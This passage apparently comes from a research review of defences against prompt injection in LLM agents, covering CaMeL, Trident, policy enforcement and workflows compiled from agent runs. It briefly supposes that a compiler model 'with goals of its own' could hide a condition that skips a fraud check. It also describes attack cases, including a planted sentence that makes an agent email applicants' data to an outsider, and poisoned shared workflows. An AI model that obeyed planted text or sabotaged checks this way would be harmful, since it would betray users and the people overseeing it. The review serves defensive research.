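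The same experiments give more direct evidence about discretion. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43% of cases where the request named the action and all its details. The rate was 64% when some details had to come from outside data, and 88% when the data determined the action itself. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but the pattern is consistent with agents becoming easier to hijack as their instructions leave more for them to decide.

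### When the data has to decide the plan

*Trident* (2026) introduces a harder benchmark, ReplanInject, in which part of the plan depends on outside content in 43 of the 45 tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to do whatever a caterer requests by email. No attack succeeded against CaMeL on this benchmark, but this is partly because CaMeL did so little. It completed only 7% to 9% of the tasks when there was no attack. With GPT-4.1, it completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In another 574, its policy refused a call that contained nothing from an attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data.

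Trident lets outside data influence the plan but limits how much. The planning model never receives the untrusted text. It can send a second model questions that each have a fixed set of possible answers. Software adds up the bits that these answers can carry, along with those carried by feedback such as a refused call. If the total is b bits, an attacker can select among at most 2ᵇ different runs, given the same trusted inputs and random choices. The researchers proved this bound and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

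Trident completed 54% to 74% of attacked ReplanInject tasks, depending on the model. No attack succeeded when a simulated user rejected every approval request that showed the attacker's action. When the user approved everything, up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded. A run cost $0.10 to $0.24, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent. The researchers chose older models because the latest ones resist the standard attacks. The results therefore compare defences and don't measure the danger to a current agent.

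The bound counts possible outcomes but does not measure how harmful they are. A question about whether an item is damaged, wrong or unwanted carries about 1.6 bits, so a customer's message can select at most three outcomes, but one of them may be an unjustified $40 refund. The typical ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits of influence, enough to select among about 524,000 runs, yet Trident still stopped the attacks. The researchers credit hiding text, the policies and the user's review, because the limits on bits never took effect in the main tests.

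Restricting an agent's actions works better when people have reviewed the policies that set the restrictions. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing it word by word. At each step, software removes tools and arguments that the task's policy forbids. When people had checked and revised the policies, no adaptive attack succeeded in any of the four test areas. With the same enforcement but policies that a language model wrote once and no one checked, about 10% of attacks succeeded in banking and none in the other three areas. The policies limit which actions an agent may take but, unlike a workflow, don't prescribe a sequence.

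A secure plan can also lose its protection when it passes work to another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first read job applications from a database, the second summarised them, and the third was told to send the summary to a colleague. The summary included a planted sentence. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted instruction, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. On a larger benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with each agent protected individually. The rate fell to 0.0% when the agents passed trusted instructions and untrusted data separately. A refund workflow has the same weakness if its fallback pastes the customer's message into an unconstrained agent's instructions.

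None of these experiments tested a workflow mined from an agent's runs:

| Source | Where the procedure or limits come from | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Malik | mined from agent runs | cost and operation, no injection attacks |
| El Yadouni and Li | mined from agent runs | data dependencies and correct execution, no injection attacks |
| CaMeL, as tested by Ma and colleagues | a model writes a plan for each request | injection attacks |
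| Trident | people write general rules, and a model narrows them for each task | injection attacks |
| Cardei and colleagues | people or a model write a policy for each task | injection attacks |

The closest mined examples are Dang's firewall, described earlier, and *AgentGuardian* (2026), which learns an agent's normal sequences of actions during a trial phase and then restricts the agent to them. Both limit a free agent instead of replacing it. A mined workflow has fixed steps, as CaMeL does, so it should also stop planted text from adding new ones. It doesn't automatically include CaMeL's value tracking or policies, which protect the arguments passed to each step.

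### Rules in code and rules in prompts

Hand-written workflows also provide evidence on whether enforcing a rule in code works better than telling a model to follow it. In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) had experts write procedures as programs that call a model only at fixed points. They report that 35.6% of the resulting plans met every requirement on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, compared with 18.0% for ATLAS, a group of cooperating agents using the same model.

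The blueprint had 11 violations of commonsense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, while ATLAS had 275. But it had 336 violations of the user's explicit requirements, such as the budget, while ATLAS had 265. The experts had mainly written commonsense rules into the code, so fixing the procedure reduced violations of those rules but not of the user's requirements.

There is reason to be cautious about the exact figures. Only 54% of the blueprint's plans passed every commonsense check, so 1,000 plans could not have had just 11 violations in total. Its pass rates also correspond to whole numbers of plans if the total is 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set, but not if it is 1,000. Qiu and colleagues may therefore have scored the blueprint on different tasks from those used for ATLAS.

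In a second, more direct test, the researchers put all of the blueprint's rules into the other agents' prompts and compared the systems on 100 tasks. The blueprint scored 37.2 and the best of the others scored 24.5. The scale is unclear, because the researchers define the score as the average share of requirements met, but the main results would put that share at about 71% for the blueprint. The blueprint's higher score still supports enforcing rules in code, because every system had the same rules.

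Qiu and colleagues also describe a workflow that diagnoses memory problems on servers. One step copies a server's memory, which briefly freezes the server, so the code first confirms that it isn't serving customers. Copies taken from busy servers fell from about six a quarter to none. In a separate test, the researchers removed a check that the diagnosis had evidence to work with. The workflow then analysed an empty result and invented a memory leak, much as an agent choosing its own steps had done. The workflow's steps were still fixed, so it was the check that had prevented this error. A mined workflow will contain such a check only if the agent made it during the recorded runs or somebody adds it.

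### Trust in the model that compiles the workflow

The compiler makes its choices only once, so any mistake it makes affects every later run. Suppose it added a condition that skips the fraud check when an order note contains a certain phrase. The workflow would still reproduce all ten logged runs, because none of them contained the phrase. The condition could come from a misunderstanding, an instruction planted in a trace, or a model with goals of its own.

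El Yadouni and Li treat the program that the compiler produces as untrusted. Software checks it against a specification and rejects it if repairs fail. This catches errors in translating the specification into a program. But the specification itself comes from model-driven analysis of the traces, so if the model misread the traces, the program could match the specification and still be wrong. They also did not test the program that selects a workflow for each request, which they acknowledge matters when the workflow's last step moves money.

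A check offers better protection if it doesn't depend on who wrote the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds such a check to CaMeL. Before a plan runs, a tool examines its possible paths for violations of ordering rules, such as a rule that requires confirmation before a high-impact action. If the tool can't determine where a value came from, it treats the value as untrusted. A similar tool would find the hidden path around the fraud check even if a reviewer had missed the condition, but its ordering rules wouldn't catch a wrong amount. The shop would then need to trust the tool and its own list of rules, but not the compiler's ordering of the steps.

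The traces may come from strangers. *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories* (2026) concerns online collections where many agents upload their runs and large models turn them into shared workflows. An attacker who corrupts a shared workflow can mislead every agent that uses it. In the proposed defence, agents sign their runs cryptographically. An agent that downloads a workflow also receives some of the signed runs behind it and checks the workflow's steps against them. A signed run can still be wrong, because the signature only proves who submitted it.

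### Harm in the cases that remain

Even a flawless workflow protects only the cases it handles. Suppose 75% of a company's cases are routine and agents cause harm in 1% of them, while the other 25% are novel and agents cause harm in 4%. If workflows take over all the routine cases and cut the harm rate there to 0.1%, the overall rate falls from 1.75% to about 1.08%, because agents still handle the novel cases.

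| | Share of all cases | Harm before | Harm after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| routine | 75% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.75% | 0.075% |
| novel | 25% | 4% | 4% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| total | 100% | | | 1.75% | 1.075% |

Moving three quarters of the runs to workflows cuts harm in routine cases by 90%, but total harm by only 39%. Novel cases account for 93% of the remaining harm. Even perfect workflows could not reduce the overall harm rate below 1%.

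The benefit shrinks further if harmful novel cases are more severe than harmful routine ones. If a harmful routine case costs $40 and a harmful novel one $400, the expected loss per 1,000 cases falls from $4,300 to $4,030, or by 6%. A promotion rule like Malik's makes this pattern likely because it selects the procedures that agents already carry out most reliably, so the workflows take over the cases where agents were least dangerous.

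The calculation also assumes that every novel case reaches an agent or a person. Suppose a tenth of novel cases look routine and end up in a workflow. If the workflow causes harm in 31% of those cases, the overall harm rate returns to 1.75%, which erases the gain. A high rate is plausible because the workflow applies a procedure designed for a different kind of case.

### Noticing that a case is unusual

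A free agent may recognise such a case without being told what to look for. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gives limited evidence from prompt injection tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. Under the default prompt, no attack succeeded in the reported trials, but the agent often put off financial actions when details of the request were unclear. The researchers then told it to act without asking for clarification, to reduce the effect of this hesitation on their measurements. The hesitation may have stopped some attacks, but it would also have delayed legitimate payments.

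A refund workflow pauses only where someone has written a condition for it. Suppose a customer reports that her shoes are too small and adds that her former partner placed the order from her account. The workflow classifies the item as unwanted, finds a low fraud score and refunds the card used for the order, even though that card may belong to the former partner. Each step follows the approved procedure, but an agent that read the whole message might have stopped to ask who should receive the money.

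The shop can keep some of this ability without giving the model control of the payment. Before the workflow pays a refund, a model could read the full case and decide only whether to continue or pass it to a person. If it wrongly paused 2% of 1,000 monthly refunds, an employee would have 20 extra cases to read each month. Planted text could stop the model from pausing a refund, but the refund would still have to pass every other check in the workflow.
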